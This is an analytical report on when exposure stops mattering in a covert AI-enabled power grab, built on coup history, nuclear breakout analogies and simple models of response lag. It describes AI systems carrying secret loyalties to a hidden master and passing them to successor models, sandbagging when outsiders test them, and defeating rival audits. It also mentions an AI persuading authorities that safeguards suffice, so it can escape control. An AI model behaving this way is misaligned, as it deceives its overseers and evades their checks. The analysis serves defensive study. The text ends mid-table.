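# The point of no return in a covert AI power grab

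## Covert AI power grabs and the race against exposure

A covert AI power grab is a hidden attempt by one person or a small group to gain unchecked power over a state or other major institution using advanced AI. Power is unchecked when nobody can veto, dismiss or prosecute the people who hold it. For example, a president begins a covert AI power grab by secretly arranging for the army's robots to obey the president regardless of what the law requires. Winning an election with AI-written advertisements does not count, because courts, a legislature and the next election still limit what the winner can do.

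*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a power grab. An AI company's chief executive has great influence over how the company trains its models and who may use them. A head of government often has lawful command of the army and a say in what it buys. Senior officers have the most direct access to weapons. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenario involves someone who at first wants much less power, and who may sincerely believe that holding back would lead to a catastrophe. This makes early discovery harder, because the person does not start out plotting a power grab.

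Tom Davidson describes two main kinds of coup that don't involve AI in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send troops to seize important buildings, announce that they are in charge and wait to see whether anyone resists. In an executive coup, a sitting head of government seizes unchecked power, usually over years, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and changing the laws. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Executive coups are also rare there, but Davidson considers them the more realistic danger even without AI.

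### Why a few people might be enough

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Seizing a state also requires people to carry rifles, process arrests, run ministries and keep power stations going, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

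There have been many such refusals in history. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals showed the country what Nixon was doing, and the outcry helped end his presidency. People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unwilling to go along with it.

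Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of these reluctant helpers. Davidson and colleagues make a rough calculation of how much, starting from an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for one human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent workers. This range is too wide to be a forecast, but even its low end is larger than most armies. Each AI worker could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800.

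For a plot that depends on secrecy, the size of this workforce matters less than the absence of people in it. Human workers might refuse an order because they have family among the protesters, or tell a friend at a newspaper about the plot. AI systems can also refuse orders if their developers have trained them to, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them this way. So a lot depends on whom the systems obey and who gets to use them.

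### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three things that would make an AI-enabled coup much more likely. Two of them concern "loyalty", which here refers only to whose instructions and interests a system's behaviour serves.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person instead of an institution or the law. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

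An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its proper users. Suppose a chief executive tells the company's AI research systems to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that model builds the same loyalty into its successors. Some generations later, the army tests one of those successors, finds nothing wrong and installs it in its drones.

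Exclusive access means that only a few people can use an AI much more capable than anyone else's. For example, a handful of executives might keep a model with superhuman hacking ability to themselves, on the grounds that it is too dangerous to share, and then use it to take control of military robots the state already uses.

By a secret loyalty, Davidson and colleagues mean that an AI system works flexibly and reliably towards its hidden master's ends, even in situations the master never foresaw. This is broader than a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs. In April 2025 they judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, since it would take a lot of technical work by many people. They expected it to become easier as AI took over the research. They also expected the first insertion to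 be the hardest, because honest models might still detect and oppose it. Once compromised models do most of the development, they can help to compromise the next ones.

The three factors reinforce one another. A company whose research systems openly obey the chief executive could use them to build secret loyalties into its products. Exclusive access to the best AI helps to hide these loyalties, because auditors with weaker tools may not detect them.

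These routes also differ in what outsiders could discover. A secret loyalty is trained into a model, so training data and logs may contain proof of it. Singular loyalty may be public from the start, but only the ruler may know how they plan to use it. With exclusive access, outsiders don't know how capable the private model is. Davidson and colleagues point out that a small group could hide even this by having a secretly loyal model deliberately underperform when outsiders test it.

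### The race

The plotters need time in secret because, at the start, other people can still stop them. How much time they need depends on the route. Hiding a loyalty in military equipment is slow, since the army has to order, test and deploy the systems, and the loyalty has to stay secret throughout. Exclusive access to advanced AI could work much faster. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. If so, a group at the leading company that stayed hidden for a few months might end up years ahead of everyone else.

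The plotters are racing against exposure, which happens when people able to act against the plot receive evidence good enough to act on. An engineer who finds that a training run used far more computing power than was recorded has only a suspicion. It becomes exposure if the engineer can show the company's board the instructions that told the model whom to serve, and the board can check that they are genuine. The same evidence changes nothing yet if it reaches only someone with no authority, no allies and no way to publish it.

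Many different people could act on such evidence, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Who learns of the plot | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Colleagues in the company, ministry or army unit | Refuse to take part, save the logs and a copy of the model, warn the board, a regulator or the press |
| The company's board | Dismiss the chief executive, close the plotters' accounts, halt training, bring in outside auditors |
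| The government and legislature | Arrest the plotters, take over data centres, cancel contracts, impeach a president |
| The army | Refuse illegal orders, protect key buildings, disconnect suspect weapons |
| The courts | Authorise searches, freeze assets, rule orders unlawful and so give officials legal grounds to disobey |
| The public | Protest, strike, boycott, vote the plotters out |
| Rival AI companies | Examine the suspect models with tools of similar strength, supply replacements |
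| Foreign states | Pass on intelligence, shelter witnesses, impose sanctions, refuse to recognise a new regime |

A real plot would shorten this list. A plotter who heads the government may have authority over the police and prosecutors, and one who runs a company may have chosen its board. Davidson and colleagues warn that strikes and civil disobedience could lose their force once AI workers can replace the strikers, which would remove the means of resistance that worked in Ghana. Rival companies can examine a model only while their own AI is good enough to find what its makers hid, and a country with a single dominant AI project may have no competent outsider. Foreign states may keep their freedom to act the longest, since a coup in one country leaves other countries' armies and economies intact. But they also have the least access to evidence and the most reason to fear fighting whoever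 commands the new weapons.

Most of these responders also depend on one another. Courts need police to enforce their orders, and a board that dismisses its chief executive needs engineers willing to change the passwords. This hardly matters early on, when there are many people to turn to, but it matters much more once the plotters have replaced some of them.

### How near the preconditions are in late 2026

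There is no known case of a covert AI power grab, successful or failed. A completed seizure of a government would be hard to miss, so the lack of known cases is good evidence that none has taken place. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has begun to prepare one. Outsiders can still look at the preconditions, some of which are closer to being met than they were in April 2025.

AI now does a sizeable part of the work of building AI. Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in August 2026, according to company figures reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). The share was under 1% in February, according to *Claude Already "Leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D* (Yang, 2026), a report in Chinese, which explains that AI "leads" when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions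 and supervise. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were active on its main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. For now, a secret project run through those agents would have to get past human supervisors and automatic screening, though these wouldn't help much if the plotters were in charge of both.

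Outsiders see little of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like that of its own risk teams. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out an early test of outside access, spending about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. That is an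 ordinary commercial reason, but someone with something to hide could give the same one, and readers of the published version would have no way to tell the difference.

On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Few would call this caution a plot, since the people in that debate worry about AI that nobody can control. Keeping a model in-house for safety still moves a company some way towards exclusive access, but the company falls well short of it as long as many employees can use the model or at least know what it can do. The news got out because more than two dozen sources spoke to Mills. A company that had replaced those employees with AI agents would have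 had far fewer people who could tell a reporter.

AI is further behind in armed force. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, using AI to pick out targets and killing at least two soldiers. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) reports that thirteen years of United Nations talks had produced nothing binding by November 22, 2026. A week before that date, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). But a drone that destroys whatever it finds in a chosen field cannot hold a parliament building, guard prisoners or patrol a capital for months. The military coups that most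 worry Davidson and colleagues require machines that can fully replace soldiers, and a plotter in late 2026 would still have to win over human soldiers.

This suggests that exposure would probably still work today. A chief executive or minister caught with a secretly loyal model would face colleagues who can refuse, a board or legislature that can act, and soldiers with no particular reason to help. But AI may replace the colleagues and soldiers, and the board or legislature may come to rely on the systems under suspicion. If the same evidence emerged a few years later, the same people might be convinced and alarmed but unable to act.

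## What "point of no return" means

The point of no return is the time after which exposure no longer appreciably raises the chance that opponents will undo a covert AI power grab. Finding it means comparing two versions of the same plot. In one version, exposure comes at time t. In the other it doesn't, and events carry on as they otherwise would, which may include exposure at some later date. Let U₁(t) be the chance that opponents undo the grab if exposure comes at t, and U₀(t) the chance if it doesn't. The value of exposure is the difference:

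V(t) = U₁(t) − U₀(t)

The point of no return is the time when V(t) falls close to zero and stays there. "Undo" covers both stopping the plot before it succeeds and taking power back afterwards. The threshold for "close to zero" is a matter of choice, but five percentage points would do for most purposes. The phrase "point of no return" was already in use, but this definition is new to this report.

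Suppose a whistleblower who reached the company's board in March would raise opponents' chance of stopping the plot from 30% to 90%. They would have a 30% chance even without the whistleblower because plots also fail through quarrels, bad luck and later leaks. If the same whistleblower in September would raise the chance only from 10% to 12%, and later exposure would do no better, September is past the point of no return.

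The definition uses a difference because a regime can fall long after exposure has stopped mattering. Hitler's fell in 1945 because foreign armies destroyed it, and new evidence about how he took power would not have brought it down. The difference is also near zero for a hopeless plot, which will fail whether or not anyone reports it, so the idea is only useful for plots with a fair chance of succeeding. The words "and stays there" are needed because V(t) can be small early on and rise later, since exposure in the first week may add very little if a leak in the fifth week would have worked just as well.

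V(t) can even be negative. In a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chief executive of a leading AI company plants secret loyalties in its models before deciding whether to use them. Exposure could push someone in that position into a takeover they might otherwise never have attempted.

### Breakout time and response lag

Plotters who learn they have been exposed can expect to lose their access, their jobs and perhaps their freedom, so their best remaining option may be to strike at once with whatever they have ready. Exposure therefore starts a race between the plotters and their opponents. Breakout time, B(t), is how long the plotters would need to complete the seizure openly if exposure came at time t. Response lag, L(t), is how long their opponents would need to believe the evidence, decide what to do and do it. Exposure helps only if the countermeasures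 take effect before the plotters finish, that is, while B(t) > L(t).

Suppose a plot will reach its open seizure in week 20, the remaining work takes as long in the open as in secret, and the response lag is always six weeks. Breakout time in week t is then 20 − t weeks, so exposure helps only while 20 − t > 6, or before week 14. From week 14 on, exposure comes too late, although the plot is still hidden and nobody seizes anything until week 20.

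The lag may also grow, for example because the responders come to depend on the plotters' AI. If the lag at week t is 6 + 0.25t weeks, exposure helps while 20 − t > 6 + 0.25t, or t < 11.2. The point of no return then comes earlier, at about week 11.

| Week of exposure | Breakout time (weeks) | Time to spare with a fixed lag of 6 | Growing lag | Time to spare with the growing lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
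| 0 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 11 | 9 | 3 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 9.5 | −3.5 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 10 | −6 |

The rule assumes, for simplicity, that the plotters learn of their exposure immediately, that countermeasures work if they arrive in time, and that a completed seizure stands. The first assumption matters a good deal because plotters who no longer have to hide may work faster, since they can stop disguising training runs and waiting for quiet moments. If they work twice as fast in the open, breakout time is (20 − t)/2, and with a six-week lag the point of no return falls at week 8. If investigators keep their discovery secret, they avoid this speedup and have the full 20 − t weeks, which puts the point of no return at week 14, six weeks later. Working openly could also slow the plotters down, because people who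 had been helping unknowingly might stop.

AI could shorten breakout time far more than it shortens the time needed to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up human deliberation or institutional schedules. They imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The law also imposes some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

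If the plotters in the example could work ten times faster in the open, their breakout time would be at most two weeks, even on the plot's first day. With a six-week lag, exposure would always come too late. Only defences already in place could help, such as a rule that no single person can change a model's training.

### The nuclear comparison

"Breakout time" comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's at two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened it to about twelve months, which supporters said gave other countries time to respond. By June 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits, estimates ranged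 from three to six months.

A country that starts making bomb material may go unnoticed for a while, so outsiders need breakout time to exceed the time to detect plus the time to respond. In a covert AI power grab, exposure starts the dash, so outsiders need only the time to respond. The closer nuclear parallel is a "sneak-out", in which a country builds its bomb in secret facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that American intelligence considered this the more likely route for Iran.

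Detection has to leave enough time for a response. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines "detection time" as the longest that may pass between the diversion of nuclear material and its discovery by inspectors. According to IAEA guidance reproduced by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, this should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into parts for a weapon. But if inspectors took all of that time, nobody would have any left to respond. The strategist Fred Charles Iklé had identified the general problem decades earlier. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a cheat who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He titled an article the next year *After Detection – What?* (1961).

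Breakout estimates also depend on what counts as finishing. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, judged that Iran already had enough highly enriched uranium for an explosive. American intelligence later put breakout at nine to twelve months, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*. American and Israeli strikes on Iran came between the two estimates, but the later one also included the time to build a usable device. A plotter's breakout time likewise has to include every step until the seizure is complete. A group that controls a secretly loyal model but hasn't yet installed it in any weapons may still have months of work ahead.

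A short breakout time also doesn't prove intent. Iran's breakout time fell in 2019 and 2020, but its officials announced each breach to inspectors in advance, and the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. An honest chief executive with exclusive access to a very capable model could also have a short breakout time, which would mean that everyone else would get little warning if the chief executive's intentions changed.

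### Related ideas

The open seizure usually comes after the point of no return, by six weeks in the fixed-lag example, but it can come before if opponents can reverse a completed takeover. Detection is also different, because weeks may pass between the first suspicion and exposure. Researchers who count coups commonly call one successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a test based only on what happened, not on what exposure could have changed. Lock-in is a much stronger condition because it means that a regime can last indefinitely, whereas a dictator could be past the point of no return and still lose power thirty years later.

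The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the whole world. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, uses the term for military and intelligence capabilities that could neutralise adversaries' defences and deterrents. Both uses compare one actor's strength with everybody else's. The point of no return depends instead on what people would still do if they had evidence of the plot. A plot can pass that point without a decisive strategic advantage. For example, the new ruler of a medium-sized country may be weaker than several neighbours, but none of them is willing to invade. A plotter can also have the advantage before passing the point of no return. A company might have AI that could defeat every army on earth, but the chief executive who is plotting to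 use it could still lose control of it to a board that has the right passwords.

The most closely related concept is Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier use of the same phrase in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), which is about AI systems that escape human control. He defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before any AI held political power. In one of his examples, a dangerous AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them not to. In another, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

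Kokotajlo returned to the idea in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), arguing that an AI could pass this point without robot armies. It could neutralise its opponents by persuading the authorities that existing safeguards had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid.

A reader's comment under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objects that a point of no return only makes sense relative to some means of intervening. In the commenter's example, a net breaks if a falling ball hits it too hard, so the moment when it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on the net's strength. Kokotajlo accepted this but pointed out that he had tied his definition to a particular "we". The definition of V(t) is narrower because it fixes the intervention as exposure, but the point of no return still depends on who receives the evidence.

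### Hard cases

Sometimes opponents could reverse a power grab only by going to war. Suppose a new dictator's power rests on a few data centres that foreign air forces could destroy, at the risk of a war that would kill millions. If there is only a 3% chance that foreign governments would accept that risk, exposing the plot can raise the chance of stopping it by at most three percentage points. The plot is then past the point of no return, even though its opponents have the bombs to end it. The point of no return therefore depends partly on what the opponents care about. It comes sooner if the plotter gets nuclear weapons, because resistance becomes more dangerous. It may come later if the plotter starts massacring people, because that could make foreign governments more willing to risk war.

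A correct accusation that nobody believes is harder to classify. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, rival executives suspect the chief executive and win permission for their own AIs to audit the company's. The company's much stronger AI detects the tests and defeats them. The audits find nothing, and officials attribute the rivals' doubts to envy. The rivals are right, but they have only a suspicion, so exposure has not happened.

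If the rivals had obtained authentic records of the corrupted training and the government had taken a month to accept them, that would count as exposure with a month of response lag. If the government had never accepted them, the lag would be infinite. "Good enough to act on" has to mean good enough for a competent and reasonably open-minded responder, because otherwise no evidence would qualify if a board were stubborn enough.

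The scenario also shows a limit of the definition. V(t) measures what evidence would achieve if somebody had it, not whether anyone could get it. Once the AI can fool every auditor, a plot may be practically impossible to discover even while people could still stop it. For anyone trying to prevent a takeover, that is nearly as bad as being past the point of no return, but the remedy is different. They need better ways of finding evidence, such as logs that the chief executive can't alter, rather than a faster response.

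People may also recognise the point of no return only in hindsight. In *Against GDP*, Kokotajlo suggests that European domination of much of the world had passed that point by 1700. In the year 1000 nobody could have said which region's people and culture would come to dominate, but by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans. World economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so the economic figures of 1700 would not have shown this dominance. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and the conquests were not secret. The point of no return in a covert plot would be even harder to date, because the plotters' opponents would not know when the seizure was planned, how much work remained or how quickly the plotters could finish it. The plotters, in turn, might not know how fast their opponents could respond. They would still have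 a strong reason to announce that resistance was pointless, because people who believe this may not resist.

Opponents can also gain strength. Suppose no outsider can remove a secret loyalty from the army's drones in June, but in October a rival company releases a tool that can. If evidence that was useless in June would now let the army repair its drones in time, V(t) has risen again, and June was not the point of no return. Because the definition requires V(t) to stay near zero, saying that a plot has passed the point of no return is partly a forecast about its opponents. Such forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so it makes sense to preserve evidence even when nobody can use it yet. Gabriel Alfour, who writes about AI policy, argues that a single G20 country could conceivably once have made banning superintelligent AI a priority, but that such unilateral leadership is now close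 to unthinkable. Political will can return after an election or a disaster, though, while an army that has dismissed its soldiers may need years to train new ones.

### One line or several

Uncertainty about the response lag spreads the point of no return over a period of weeks. Suppose the plot with a breakout time of 20 − t weeks faces a response lag that is equally likely to be anything from three to nine weeks. Suppose also that opponents always stop the plot if they act in time and never undo it otherwise, and that it always succeeds if it isn't exposed. Exposure is then certain to stop the plot before t = 11 and certain to fail after t = 17. Exposure lowers the plot's chance of success by 50 percentage points at t = 14 and by about 17 at t = 16. The reduction falls below five percentage points only after t = 16.7.

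Applying the simple rule to the average lag of six weeks gives the time when exposure is as likely to fail as to work. The definition gives a time nearly three weeks later, after which exposure is hardly worth attempting. An official who treated week 14 as the deadline would give up while exposure still had a real chance of working. Kokotajlo makes a similar allowance in *Against GDP*, where he expects his own point of no return to be an extended period of fading influence rather than a single day.

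The point of no return also depends on who is responding. Suppose the breakout time is 20 − t weeks, the company's board could act within two weeks, and the legislature could act within eight. The board's point of no return is then week 18, and the legislature's is week 12. If the plotters copy their model in week 10 to computers outside the board's control, the board has to act before then, so its point of no return moves to week 8. The legislature's stays at week 12 because it can still send police to the new computers. The legislature now has more time than the board, even though it acts more slowly, because its powers last longer.

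When any one of several responders could stop the plot alone, the plot's point of no return is the latest of their individual points of no return. When responders depend on one another, their delays add up. If a court needs three weeks to issue an order and police need two more to carry it out, their combined delay is five weeks and their point of no return is week 15.

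## Control of armed force

Most responses to a covert AI power grab depend, in the end, on armed people obeying a lawful authority. If a legislature sends police to seize a plotter's computers, for example, the police must be willing to go, and nobody stronger must turn them back. Some coup plotters have taken a country with a small fraction of its army, and others have failed while formally commanding all of it. This history suggests that the point of no return doesn't necessarily come when the plotters control more force than everyone else.

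### How few soldiers it takes

Davidson and colleagues cite three very small coups, with numbers from Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). In Gabon, 150 men overthrew President Léon M'ba. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 men deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, which put Jerry Rawlings in power for nineteen years. These armies were small, but the plotters were still a minority in each. Dahomey's army had about 800 men a few years before the coup, so the 60 plotters were probably less than a tenth of it.

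The plotters in these coups never had to defeat the rest of the army, because most of it stayed out of the way. In Gabon, for example, the senior officers stayed at home. Davidson and colleagues list reasons why soldiers might not intervene: fear of bloodshed, threats against key people, political pressure, a belief that the public supports the coup, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia.

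About half of coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They defined an attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the head of government. They counted it as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, the usual test, which they called "somewhat arbitrary" but easier to check than the plotters' real aims. They have kept updating the list under the same rule. Success rates ranged from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia, except in Europe, where four of twelve attempts succeeded.

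These figures are a poor guide to how often exposure stops a plot in its hidden stage. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Their list therefore omits conspiracies that end in arrests before anyone attempts a coup. They also left out seizures of power by leaders already in office, so neither an executive coup nor the South Korean president's attempt at martial law in December 2024 would count.

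The success rate of coups may also reflect when plotters choose to act more than how vulnerable governments are. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. In a simple version of this idea, plotters gain G if they win and lose C if they fail, so they act once their chance of success p satisfies pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(G + C). If G and C are equal, they act once p exceeds one half. A technology that makes coups easier might therefore lead to more attempts without changing the success rate. Capozza also holds that a group's influence in a coup comes from its weapons, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the seat of power, and that having more people adds nothing.

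### Backing the expected winner

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that so many soldiers stand aside because a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers may face prison or death if they resist a successful coup or join a failed one, so each tries to guess which side the others will take.

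*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, explains why Singh rejects the view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh argues that both sides want to rule the country and neither wants to ruin it in a civil war, so the side that appears to be losing usually surrenders or flees. He also rejects the view that a coup is an election among officers, who choose the side they agree with. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their politics had little to do with their choice. They had thought about their own interests and their duty to their soldiers, and had backed the side more likely to win.

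Suppose an officer deciding whether to join a coup would lose 20 units of well-being by ending up on the losing side, and would gain 1 unit, whoever wins, by siding with the government, which the officer prefers. If the coup has probability q of succeeding, joining it has an expected value of −20(1 − q), and resisting it has an expected value of 1 − 20q. Joining is better when q is above 52.5%. An officer who slightly prefers the government will therefore help overthrow it if the coup looks a little more likely to succeed than to fail.

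Plotters try to make it look as if they have already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and it includes convincing senior officers that most of the army has already changed sides when it hasn't. Plotters traditionally do this by taking over the main radio or television station. In Singh's account, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have won and that everyone important supports them, rather than to explain why their cause is just. The announcement may become true because people believe it. Generals have an advantage over junior officers because they have more connections and more influence over what other commanders hear. According to a passage quoted at the start of The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, some plotters arrange so much in advance that they can announce they are in charge without moving any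 troops.

Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Singh's statistics begin in 1950, and seven of the eight coups the book studies closely took place in Ghana. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler was alive. When Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers were considering joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Few officers would defy someone they regarded as divine, and the revolt ended within four days.

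The calculation above fits both views. If siding with the government is worth 20 units to an officer instead of 1, joining the coup is never better, however likely it is to succeed. Most officers in Singh's cases seem to have been close to the 1-unit example, while many German and Japanese officers were closer to the 20-unit one. Exposing a covert AI power grab could therefore lead officers to resist either by showing them that others will resist or by making the plot so repugnant to them that they don't wait for others.

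Broadcasts have also lost some of their power. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and announced their takeover, as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan addressed the nation by phone in response, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. An AI-assisted plotter could try to drown out such messages with convincing fakes. The confusion might keep officers from acting, which often helps plotters, but the fakes would also give officers a reason to doubt the plotters' own announcement of victory.

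### Three seizures that came undone

The Gabonese coup took place in February 1964, although Davidson and colleagues date it to 1963. On 17 February an aide told President M'ba that there were unusually many troops outside the capital, Libreville. This was only a suspicion, and M'ba made little of it. That night about 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police officers took the presidential palace, arrested M'ba and occupied the radio station, the post office and the airport, without firing a shot.

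The same aide alerted the French government, which had a defence treaty with Gabon, and President de Gaulle decided to put M'ba back in office. The first 50 French paratroopers landed at 10:50 the next morning. More than 600 had arrived by the end of the day, about as many soldiers as the whole Gabonese army had. The rebels had closed the airport but had not blocked the runway. They surrendered on 19 February, and M'ba was back in Libreville two days later. Davidson and colleagues count the coup as successful, but by Powell and Thyne's rule it failed.

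The plotters had won inside Gabon and lost only because France chose to send in troops. France had also disliked recent coups in Dahomey, Togo and the former French Congo, but had done nothing about them. The same seizure in a neighbouring country might have been past the point of no return by morning. This kind of rescue is hardly imaginable for a plot in the United States or China, because no foreign government could land paratroopers in Washington or Beijing to restore the ousted government.

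The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 already had the commanders on their side, because their group included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service. On 18 August they cut off President Gorbachev at a holiday residence in Crimea. The next morning they announced that he was too ill to govern, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one of the tanks outside the republic's parliament and called for resistance.

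According to Singh's analysis, which Orbach recounts, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had no support and that soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation. The plotters planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August, but officers in the units assigned to lead the assault were unwilling to attack. The plotters called it off because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey. The army began to withdraw on 21 August, and Gorbachev was back in Moscow early the next day.

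The Venezuelan coup of April 2002 depended on the claim that President Hugo Chávez had agreed to resign. On 11 April, gunfire killed about nineteen people around an opposition march in Caracas, and senior officers demanded that Chávez resign. Early on 12 April, the country's most senior general announced on television that he had agreed. That afternoon Pedro Carmona, a business leader, took the presidential oath and issued a decree dissolving the legislature and the supreme court.

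Meanwhile, the attorney general had got live television time, apparently to announce his own resignation, and used it to say that Chávez had not resigned. The broadcasters cut him off. On 13 April Chávez wrote a note from captivity saying that he had not resigned, and a soldier smuggled it out. A paratroop general in Maracay, west of the capital, refused to recognise Carmona. Crowds surrounded the presidential palace, and the guards inside retook it for Chávez. He returned in the early hours of 14 April, about two days after his resignation was announced.

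The coup collapsed partly because the truth about the resignation came out, but Carmona's decree had also alarmed some of the officers who put him in power. The general's announcement was also partly true, since Chávez had been discussing terms for resigning. Still, the false claim mattered a great deal, because recognising the new government meant joining a coup unless the president had resigned and left the office vacant. The value of exposure, V(t), was still high after the plotters had occupied the palace and sworn in a president.

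### A chain of garrisons

Because officers watch one another, a small change in an army can also have a large effect. Suppose a country has ten garrisons, and each will resist a coup once enough of the others do. The boldest will resist alone. The next needs to see one other garrison resisting, the one after that needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, which needs nine. When a coup begins, the boldest garrison resists, then the second joins it, then the third, until all ten are resisting. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a very similar example in 1978 to explain how riots spread.

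Now suppose the government replaces the threshold-3 garrison with machines that never refuse an order and that the plotters control. The garrisons with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 resist as before. The next human garrison needs to see four others resisting, but only three are, so it stays in its barracks, and so do the remaining five. By taking over a tenth of the army, the plotters have cut the number of garrisons that resist from ten to three.

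The number of garrisons that resist depends on which one the plotters replace. Replacing the garrison with threshold k leaves exactly k resisting. An average of 4.5 would resist if the plotters chose at random, but none would if they could identify and replace the boldest garrison.

Exposure could change this by making officers bolder. Suppose proof of the plot makes every garrison willing to act with one fewer other garrison alongside it, so that a threshold of 4 becomes 3 and a threshold of 0 stays at 0.

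| Garrisons replaced by machines | Garrisons that resist without proof | Garrisons that resist with proof |
|---|---|---|
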